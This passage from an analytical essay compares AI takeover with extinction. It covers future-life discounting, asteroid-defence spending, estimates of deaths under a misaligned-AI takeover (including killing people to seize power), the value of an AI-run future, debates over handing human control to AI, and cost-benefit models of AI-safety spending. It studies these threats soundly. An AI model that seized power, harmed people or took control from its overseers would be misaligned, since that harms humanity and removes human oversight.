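People with children under 18 at home discounted lives 25 or more years in the future more heavily than other people did, by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is also hard to interpret as indifference to the future, because these parents probably wanted to protect their children during childhood.

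The discount rate falls as the delay grows. For delays of more than 25 years, the answers roughly fit a curve on which a life *T* years away counts as *T*<sup>−0.8</sup> of a life today. If we extended that curve over a billion years, Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would count as about three billion present ones. That is less than the 4.8 billion someone would need to find extinction uniquely bad in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. But if the exponent were −0.7 instead of −0.8, the same lives would count as about 17 billion, well above that threshold. Surveys about the next 100 years can't settle a question that depends on such small differences in the exponent.

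People's answers depend on the wording of the question as much as on the delay. In a 2003 study, Shane Frederick asked 401 people to choose between saving present and future lives, using several different wordings, and many of the versions showed no preference for the present generation. In one version, the choice was between a programme that would save 300 lives in "your generation" and one that would save 100 lives each in your generation, your children's and your grandchildren's. Eighty per cent chose the second.

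*Do people favour policies that protect future generations?* (Graham, Bland and Cookson, 2017) adapted this question for a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 adults. The policies would each save six million lives in total, but divided them differently.

| Policy | Your generation | Your children's | Your grandchildren's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the present | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
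| Nothing for the present | None | 3 million | 3 million |
| Equal shares (first version) | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Rising shares (second version) | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |

When equal shares were available, only 13% chose the policy that favoured their own generation. The researchers worried that people might be picking equal shares simply because that looked fair, so they offered another group rising shares instead. More people in that group favoured their own generation, but still under a quarter, and 51% chose rising shares. When the policies prevented floods instead of deaths, about three in ten favoured their own generation.

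These answers are very different from the American ones. If each generation comes 25 years after the last, and people discount lives as the median person did in Cropper and colleagues' surveys, the policy that does nothing for the present would be less than a quarter as good as the one that favours the present. Yet between a fifth and a quarter of the British respondents chose the policy that does nothing for the present. British respondents who had never had children were also more likely than those who had already raised them to favour their own generation when lives were at stake.

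The British question has its own bias, because "your grandchildren's generation" makes people think of those they love or hope to love, whereas "lives saved in 50 years" could be anyone's. Many of those children and grandchildren are also already alive. So the survey is good evidence that people care about the next two generations, and some evidence against the claim that the public heavily discounts future lives. It doesn't measure what anyone would give up for people in the year 3000.

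### Why fear of extinction could make people less patient

Growiec and Prettner argue that heavy discounting might be a response to the risk of extinction. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying in a given year from ordinary causes, and *M* the chance that humanity goes extinct that year. A purely selfish person has to survive both risks to enjoy anything later, so their discount rate is roughly *m* + *M*.

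Someone who cares about their whole family line, and counts each generation equally, can be more patient. If births replace deaths, someone in the family will be alive to benefit after the person who made the sacrifice has died. But having children doesn't protect the family against extinction, so the discount rate for a family of constant size is just *M*. The table shows what a benefit of 100 in 50 years would be worth today, with *m* at 2.5%.

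| Whose benefit counts | Weight on a benefit *t* years away | If *M* is 0.1% a year | If *M* is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | (1 − *m*)<sup>*t*</sup> (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup> | 27 | 17 |
| The whole family line | (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup> | 95 | 61 |

In both rows, people who come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in anything that pays off slowly. Growiec and Prettner's "paradox" is that this includes slow projects to prevent extinction, so a warning about the danger could make people less willing to pay to reduce it.

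The result assumes that people have no other reason to discount, that their chance of dying is the same at every age, and that the risk of extinction is the same every year. It also assumes that the family is large enough not to die out by bad luck, and that it neither grows nor shrinks. A growing family would have a lower discount rate because it would have more people to benefit later.

That last assumption matters most for AI. If the yearly risk is always *M*, humanity can expect to last 1/*M* years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. A project that permanently cut the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points would add 111 years to humanity's expected future if the risk started at 0.1%, but one year if it started at 1%. So prevention adds less time when the danger is greater, because something else will probably kill everyone soon anyway.

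But suppose the danger lasts for only a decade, after which the risk of extinction drops to 0.01% a year and humanity can expect another 10,000 years. Removing a 1% chance of extinction during that decade adds about 100 years to humanity's expected future, and removing a 10% chance adds about 1,000, so a greater danger is a much stronger reason to act. This example fits the view that AI will be dangerous mainly while it is new, so the paradox gives people who hold that view little reason for inaction.

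The one exception Growiec and Prettner allow is that people might support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. This is plausible, and it means that public confidence in a proposed solution may matter as much as public alarm.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether frightened people become less patient. The effect is also probably too small to explain most of the discounting that researchers measure. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' research put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, or about 0.05% a year. Someone with that belief who cared equally about every generation of their family would discount by 0.05% a year. Even a selfish person with 40 years left to live would discount by only about 2.5% a year, compared with 5% in economic models and 33% in experiments. The model still helps to interpret behaviour, because it shows that a person who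 gives equal weight to every generation can have a good reason to discount.

### The case of asteroids

Asteroids provide a cleaner test than climate change, because almost nobody profits from the danger and the means of reducing it are fairly clear. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. She was commenting on a chapter by Charles Jones, who calculated how much society should spend on AI risk.

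Spending was slow to follow. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first it provided very little money. Serious work on deflection began around 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, which is less than a dollar a year for each American.

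She then works out how much value this spending implicitly places on an American life:

1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of an impact that would destroy the United States, or a large part of it, is about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved the risk, which over ten years removes a chance of about 12 in a million.
3. With 340 million Americans at risk, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation.
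4. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, each life costs about $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark for the value of a statistical life is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier concludes that the country probably spends too little by its own usual standard, though she calls the calculation rough.

The true cost per life could be higher or lower than this estimate. Over 40% of the risk in the first step comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the third step counts them as if they would kill every American. Including only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the cost to about $1.2 million a life, and it would be higher still if many Americans survived the impact. But the calculation also covers only ten years and only Americans, and counting the whole world's population would lower the cost to about $50,000 a life. The finding that spending is low therefore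 seems fairly reliable, but the factor of ten is not.

More recent budgets suggest that asteroid defence has secure political support, though its funding is small. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by about a third but kept $304 million for planetary defence, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than the White House had requested. AGU (2026) reports that a congressional committee has proposed another $284 million for the following year to keep the launch on schedule. NASA plans to reduce planetary defence spending to around $80 million a year once it has paid for most of the telescope.

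Other countries do less. Chevalier puts European spending at about half the American level per person, mostly for a spacecraft called Hera, and finds that countries elsewhere spend almost nothing. (Hera is now studying the asteroid that DART hit, as ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* describes.)

Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a lot but find it hard to judge very small probabilities and press politicians to act on them. The Pew survey fits the second explanation better, although it is easy to call something a top priority when the question doesn't mention the cost. She also suspects that countries are leaving the work to each other, and expects this to be a bigger problem for AI, because a country that holds back on AI gives up immediate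 profits while others may move ahead.

### What behaviour can reveal

The value of a statistical life covers only people alive today. If American spending on protection against asteroids is too low by that measure, it is too low even for someone who cares nothing about future generations. So the shortfall can't be evidence of indifference to future generations in particular. It would equally suggest that Americans are nearly indifferent to their own deaths, which their spending on road and air safety contradicts.

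Cooperation problems can explain part of the gap. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its government cared only about Americans and would spend up to $7.5 million to save each one, it would stop funding more asteroid defence once the cost per life saved worldwide rose above about $320,000. If every other government did the same, the world would spend far too little, even though each country fully valued its own citizens.

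Bostrom pointed out that voters and governments care relatively little about people alive today in other countries, and Habryka replied that this was a separate moral issue. It is, but it shows that a lack of spending on a problem proves little about whether people think the problem is bad. Rich countries still haven't paid for all the bednets that would help, at about $4,000 for each life saved, but few people would infer that their citizens see nothing bad in a child dying of malaria.

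An individual who cares about extinction may also have no obvious way to help. Suppose a donor accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and treats that catastrophe as extinction. Suppose they also think the end of humanity would be as bad as eight billion deaths, in addition to the eight billion people it would kill. AI safety spending would then save the equivalent of one life for about $6,000. Bednets save a life for less, so this donor could give only to malaria charities and still think extinction uniquely bad. Someone who doubted that AI safety work achieves anything would have even less reason to fund it, however much they cared about extinction.

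Behaviour is better evidence against the strongest kind of concern. If people gave full weight to 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and a civilisation-ending impact would prevent all of them, then spending $3 billion to halve that risk for ten years would save lives at about four cents each. Even a country that expected no help from others should then want to spend vastly more, but no government does. An enormous failure of understanding or politics could explain this, but it is more likely that hardly anyone values the future in this way, which is what Bostrom said about governments. Habryka doesn't disagree, and said he would be very surprised if people's concern for humanity had much to do with adding up welfare.

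## How far an AI takeover would be like extinction

How bad an AI takeover would be compared with extinction depends on how many people survive it and how good the future is with AI systems in charge.

### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. By "misaligned" he means that the systems go badly against their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

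He considers three ways in which people might die.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems expand industry until the Earth is uninhabitable | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Killing people helps AI systems to take or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average |
| AI systems want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

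The chances of extinction add up to roughly a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average across all cases to about half of people.

People argue most about the first cause. AI systems that held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a side effect, for instance by running so much industry that the oceans boiled. But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would take extremely few resources. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could lead them to do so.

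He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20%. It might fail because the systems were impatient or racing each other, or because they never acted on such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that a weak wish exists and protects people. After allowing for the possibility that AI systems care about people much more than this, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

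The AI systems' wish to spare humans could come from training or from trade. Greenblatt thinks alien civilisations might care about humans and offer the AI systems something in exchange for sparing them. When a reader asked, he tentatively gave trade more weight than kindness, at roughly 60% to 40%. Another reader accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put the chance that AI systems would care at all about humans higher than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% in the same multiplication gives people a 12% chance of surviving the expansion.

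Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, replied that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping people alive would be an unlikely way to satisfy them. For example, an AI system that had learned to value human approval might satisfy that value better by running crude simulations that constantly praised it. Soares also doubted the story about aliens, and pointed out that most versions of it involve a step that ordinary people would call death. He agrees with Greenblatt about what survival would amount to, and thinks people could at best hope to live something like zoo animals.

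A different objection is that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and AI systems might slightly prefer a world with humans in it but prefer another galaxy to that. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it into apples. Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, which makes someone willing to give up a tiny share of what they have, however rich they are. He said even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He is probably right about people, but it is much less certain that AI systems would pick up this kind of caring from human data, and most of his 85% depends on that or on the aliens.

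The second cause depends on how strong the AI systems are when they try to take over. A system only a little more capable than humanity could be threatened by missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, so a deadly pandemic might be useful to it. Greenblatt observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, but the leaders of a coup usually need people to govern, and AI systems might not.

He defines both death and survival broadly. Death includes rewiring someone's brain so that they approve of the new rulers, and copying a mind onto a computer if the person would object on reflection. People living in shelters on a ruined planet count as surviving.

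These guesses matter most to someone who puts the present generation first. In a world of eight billion people, a takeover would cause four billion deaths in expectation, half as many as extinction, and the rest of the comparison would depend on how well the survivors lived. For someone who values humanity's continuation, the comparison depends on what has to continue. Suppose they think the end of humanity is as bad as another eight billion deaths, so that extinction is as bad as 16 billion. If only extinction ends humanity in the sense they care about, a takeover is as bad as six billion deaths, made up of the four billion expected deaths and two billion for the one-in-four chance of extinction. That makes it 38% as bad as extinction. If losing control also ends humanity in that sense, a takeover is as bad as 12 billion deaths, or 75% as bad as extinction.

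### The value of a future run by AI systems

On the total view, with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the survivors of a takeover hardly affect how it compares with extinction, which depends almost entirely on what the AI systems would do with the future.

Let *r* be the value of a future run by AI systems divided by the value of a future run by humans. If humanity goes extinct and nothing comes after it, the future is worth zero, so all the value of the human future is lost. If AI systems take over, the fraction lost is 1 − *r*.

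| *r* | Cost compared with a barren extinction | Equivalent in lives, out of 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 110% | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> lost |
| 0 | 100% | 10<sup>16</sup> lost |
| 0.25 | 75% | 7.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> lost |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10<sup>15</sup> lost |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 10<sup>12</sup> lost |
| 1.1 | None; a gain of 10% | 10<sup>15</sup> gained |

When *r* is 0.9999, a takeover is only a ten-thousandth as bad as a barren extinction, but that is still equivalent to losing a trillion lives, 125 times the present population. So even if Barnett is right that a takeover is nothing like an asteroid strike, a total utilitarian can still think it one of the worst things that could happen. If *r* is even slightly above 1, the same person should regard the takeover as an enormous gain, despite the deaths. A total utilitarian therefore needs an estimate of *r* to judge a takeover.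 Comparing a takeover to an asteroid strike can't provide that estimate, because it means assuming that *r* is zero.

The estimate of *r* must average over all possible outcomes. Someone who is 90% sure that AI systems would leave the universe with no happy minds, and otherwise expects them to do as well as humans, should use 0.1. The comparison is with the future people would really create, including any cruelty and waste, so a lower opinion of humanity raises *r*.

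### Estimates of *r*

Yudkowsky and Soares expect *r* to be about zero or worse. They discuss this in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, partly in reply to people who would welcome a takeover. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, for example, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us all, given that humans also displaced their predecessors.

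Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they object to what a hurried version would do. They think it might not be conscious and, even if it were, would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They hold "cosmopolitan" values, which welcome ways of life very unlike their own, but they think most possible minds wouldn't share them. In their view, a mind without these values would use up the resources that any other civilisation needed.

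Soares uses a parable to argue against the hope that a mind with complicated goals is bound to produce something worthwhile. A superintelligence burns the Earth for fuel, then takes apart other stars, including some that young alien civilisations depend on. It fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in which roughly human shapes act out whatever its training taught it to seek. No two shows are alike, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since dismantled itself.

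The parable shows how *r* could fall below zero without any suffering, though it isn't evidence that this is likely. If a human civilisation would have left the aliens alone, a takeover destroys their future as well as ours. One of Christiano's readers made the same point, saying that an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all. If an AI civilisation's workers suffered, *r* could be lower still.

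Christiano's position lies between the extremes. He calls an AI system a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth zero and the aligned future is worth one, a good successor must have an *r* above 0.9. He thinks some unaligned systems would qualify. His example is a new civilisation that evolves in a simulation of the Earth and is then given control. Its members would have evolved much as we did, so he sees little reason to expect them to use the universe worse than we would. He accepts that this is a hopeless way to build AI, and describes part of the argument as completely insane.

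Developers are not building AI that way, which is why Christiano's overall figure is much lower. When he made himself guess, he said that whatever value unaligned AI systems found in their own flourishing might make up for 25% of what we would lose by building them, which is an *r* of about 0.25. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

Barnett's case in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* implies an *r* near 1, with a real chance that it is higher. Besides his doubts about human priorities, he gives some reasons why people might do badly. Most people want to keep wild places wild, so they would not use that land for data centres full of conscious AI systems. Successful alignment might also produce a small number of very rich humans, whereas a takeover would produce a far larger population of AI systems with less each. If conscious AI workers are created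 mainly because they are efficient, there should be about as many of them whether humans or AIs are in charge.

Greenblatt expects most of the future's value to come from good lives that someone creates on purpose, and he thinks a minority of people could create a great many. Suppose a tenth of all wealth belonged to people who wanted to create as many good lives as possible, and the owners of the rest mostly cared about status. The status-seekers would compete for beautiful land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists. He also thinks two civilisations could both try to create good experiences and still disagree about which ones are good. By his standards, a computer running the other civilisation's favourite experiences could easily be 100 times less valuable than one running the experiences he considers best.

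Some invented numbers make it easier to see where he and Barnett part. Suppose that resources used on purpose to create good lives yield 1,000 times as much well-being as resources used for anything else. Let *h* be the share that humans would use on purpose, *a* the share that AI systems would, and *q* the quality of the lives AI systems aimed for, compared with the ones humans would choose. Then

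*r* = [*a* × *q* + (1 − *a*)/1,000] / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/1,000].

| Humans' share (*h*) | AI systems' share (*a*) | Quality of their aims (*q*) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 1 |
| 0.1% | None | – | 0.5 |
| 10% | None | – | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 1/100 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 1 | 2 |

Barnett's rough equality holds if nobody tries to create good lives, or if humans and AI systems try equally hard and equally well. If people would devote even a thousandth of their resources to creating good lives and AI systems would devote none, a takeover would lose half the value. The last row should trouble anyone who is confident that a takeover would be a disaster on the total view. The formula doesn't rule that row out, and no experiment has measured what AI systems would do with a galaxy's resources.

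All five rows assume that AI systems doing ordinary work would have experiences, and that these would be good. If the systems had no experiences under either kind of rule, the second and third rows would drop to zero, and the first would compare two empty futures.

Greenblatt concludes that a takeover would probably eliminate a high fraction of the future's value. That seems more likely than Barnett's rough equality, mainly because, as Shah said, some humans already hold the values in question. But this is a judgement about motives that nobody has been able to observe. A reasonable person could put *r* almost anywhere between zero and one, with some chance that it falls outside that range.

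### Four positions and four outcomes

The table below shows what each position implies about four possible futures. In the two columns where people survive, they have permanently lost control.

| What matters most | Extinction, nothing after | Extinction, then a flourishing AI civilisation | Comfortable disempowerment | Miserable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations | Almost the worst outcome | Costs 1 − *r*, which may be little or nothing | Costs 1 − *r*; people's comfort barely counts | Costs 1 − *r*; worse than extinction if the misery spreads |
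| People alive now | Eight billion deaths | Just as bad as if nothing followed | Little loss, and perhaps a gain | Worse than extinction if lives are not worth living |
| Humanity's continuation | The deaths, plus the end of humanity | Nearly as bad, with some consolation | From a mild loss to a grave one, depending on how much control matters | Worse than comfort, but humans still exist |
| A good future, human or not | Almost the worst outcome | Terrible for the people killed, but most of the future's value survives | Little loss if the AI systems flourish | Terrible for people, but the wider future may still be good |

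If we assume that the AI civilisation flourishes, total utilitarians in the first and last rows should agree about how bad the second column is, though they disagree about how likely it is. Someone who puts people alive today first disagrees with both about how bad it is, because they consider the second column exactly as bad as the first, however happy the machines are.

Human comfort carries much weight only in the two middle rows. Someone who cares about everyone now alive could prefer comfortable disempowerment to the world as it is, if it came with the medicine Bostrom hopes for. A total utilitarian's judgment would depend mainly on what was happening in the rest of the galaxy.

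Readers can check these rows against a 2025 classification by the philosopher Émile Torres, which sorts views about extinction by superintelligence into three families. *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. *Further-loss views* add that having no more humans is also bad, whether because of lost happiness, lost art and science, or unfinished projects. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that it would be better if humans no longer existed, although most supporters oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

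The row for people alive now describes an equivalence view, and the other three describe further-loss views. Torres's scheme groups those three together because they lead to the same conclusion about an extinction that nothing follows. Their conclusions differ only when something does follow, since a flourishing AI civilisation might replace the lost happiness without replacing what Frick or Scheffler wanted to keep.

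The classification also allows for a position missing from the table, that of the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. He would presumably consider an empty world the best of the four outcomes, provided nobody had to die early, and a civilisation of conscious machines no improvement on it. Few people agree with him, but his view means that not everyone would rank the first column as the worst outcome.

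Torres warns that Greaves and MacAskill define "human" about as broadly as Bostrom defines "humanity", so a superintelligence that killed every *Homo sapiens* might not cause "human extinction" in their sense. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone. Two people can therefore both say that we must avoid human extinction even if one hopes for a successor that the other would dread.

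In one of Torres's examples, without any violence, a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. This is like the voluntary extinction that Finneron-Burns thought would wrong nobody. But a superintelligence that persuasive could probably convince eight billion people of anything, so it would be hard to know whether their choice was really voluntary.

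### Control that people give away

People could also hand control to AI systems voluntarily, and a century later the result might look the same as a takeover, with AI systems making every important decision and people unable, in practice, to take back control.

The line between an AI takeover and AI systems gaining power through trade is blurry. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their agreements. In earlier comments, however, Greenblatt said a takeover could be entirely legal. AI systems might win the right to own property and then grow extremely rich through voluntary sales, without anyone ever having decided that they should run the world. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is similar.

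In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The article also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about wanting to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even where AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

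According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from what other leaders at Anthropic have said.

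On paper, the executives agree. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks grow. A city that lets AI drive its buses can go back to human drivers. But if AI systems ran the courts, the banks and the army as separate tasks, people might keep all their formal powers and still be unable to use them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. People could lose control this way without AI seizing it or anyone knowingly giving it up.

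Some people in the industry don't see a handover as a choice. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who calls permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI "much better" than everyone dying.

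Other things being equal, every row of the table is consistent with that ranking. But the ranking compares a handover only with death. People who could also stay in charge, or put off building superintelligence, would need a further reason to prefer the handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover.

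How much it matters whether AIs seize power or people cede it depends on one's values. For a total utilitarian, it matters through its effect on *r*, since people who chose their successors could test them first and hand over power in stages. For someone who cares most about people alive today, a peaceful handover avoids the deaths from a struggle for power, but it doesn't protect anyone if the new rulers later turn out to be indifferent to us.

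For someone who wants humanity to direct its own future, consent to an AI takeover helps less than one might expect. A few thousand employees of an AI company can't consent on behalf of eight billion people, so a handover that the company arranged would be a seizure to everyone else. Even a fair worldwide vote would bind people who weren't yet born. Parents can make some decisions that affect their children, such as selling the family house, but a generation that permanently gave up control would leave its descendants no important decisions to make. Those descendants would have no more say in the handover than if the AIs had taken control by force.

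## How much the answer changes what to do about AI

A government that fears AI can fund research to make it safer, or it can slow AI development. Safety research costs money, while a delay might lead to the deaths of people whom AI-enabled medicine would have saved. The weight one gives to future generations therefore affects the two decisions very differently.

### Spending with only the living in mind

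*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) works out what a country should pay to lower the risk that AI kills everyone, if it gives later generations no weight. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). Jones took the idea from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

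In his model, AI poses a single danger that arrives after ten years. Until then people give up a share *s* of their income each year, and the risk of extinction falls to

δ<sub>0</sub> × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)<sup>10*s*</sup>].

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets the risk at 1% and the other two figures at a half. Spending 10% of GDP a year for the decade, or one year's GDP in all, would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People should keep spending until another dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption.

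| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

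### A missing factor of ten

These results can't be right as they stand. In the baseline case, people pay 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a total of about $134,000 each. This reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model in the March 2025 version of the paper seems to include ten years of spending in calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year in calculating what people give up.

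Counting all ten years of costs reduces the best amount to spend to zero, given a 1% risk and Jones's other baseline figures. Some spending is still worthwhile in only about 15% of the simulations, or about half of them if the risk can be as high as 10%.

Many people in the field think the risk is at least 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade above 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes it. A risk ten times as large exactly cancels the missing factor of ten, so someone who accepts 10% gets Jones's 15.8% again.

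A simple calculation can also test Jones's main conclusion without his model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. That means removing about a twelfth of the risk if it is 1%, or less than a hundredth if it is 10%. Jones's claim may well be true, but it depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

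### What the money would buy

His critics also challenge this point most strongly. A reader of *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an EA Forum post, asked what the paper assumes about how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and observed that people trying to make AI safer often accuse each other of making things worse. Jones has no data on how much spending reduces risk, so he lets ξ range from 0 to 0.99.

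The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, also questions the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari gives reasons to distrust these estimates, including how the questions were framed and the respondents' overconfidence. With Covid, by contrast, people knew what was killing them and what they could do about it. Chevalier adds, in her comment on the paper, that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, while one country's AI safety research protects everyone. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, so Jones's minimum would be about as much as the country already spends on climate change.

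Lashkari also asks whether a country can separate safety spending from the pace of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow development. Jones treats the arrival of AI as given, but in an earlier paper on whether AI's benefits justify its risks, he found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced mortality. The same concern for the living can therefore favour both heavy spending on safety and fast development.

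### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a conclusion like Jones's by a more modest route. They consider a ten-year American programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of under $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and value that as follows:

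1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

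About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if we gave the unborn no weight. The weak point is the 0.1-point figure, because Shulman and Thornley defend it as conservative but don't derive it. They think 0.5 is a better estimate.

Very little of this money is for AI. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, about a three-hundredth of what Jones's minimum would come to. On their valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety spending implies a cut of one in 10,000, more than six times what is needed. There seems to be little reason to oppose spending on this scale unless one believes the research achieves nothing or does harm.

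More surprisingly, Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first. This is partly because the cheapest ways to protect the future are also good ways to protect people alive today, and partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes, and a 10% chance that an escaped disease ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

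A total utilitarian may object that "almost as much" isn't enough, since a leftover risk of 0.01 percentage points still amounts to a trillion lives out of 10<sup>16</sup>. Shulman and Thornley answer that voters wouldn't accept the sacrifices needed to remove it. For instance, a government could build sealed refuges where a few people would live permanently, ready to restart civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. But if Americans cared enough about the future to pay $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could fund extensive refuges.

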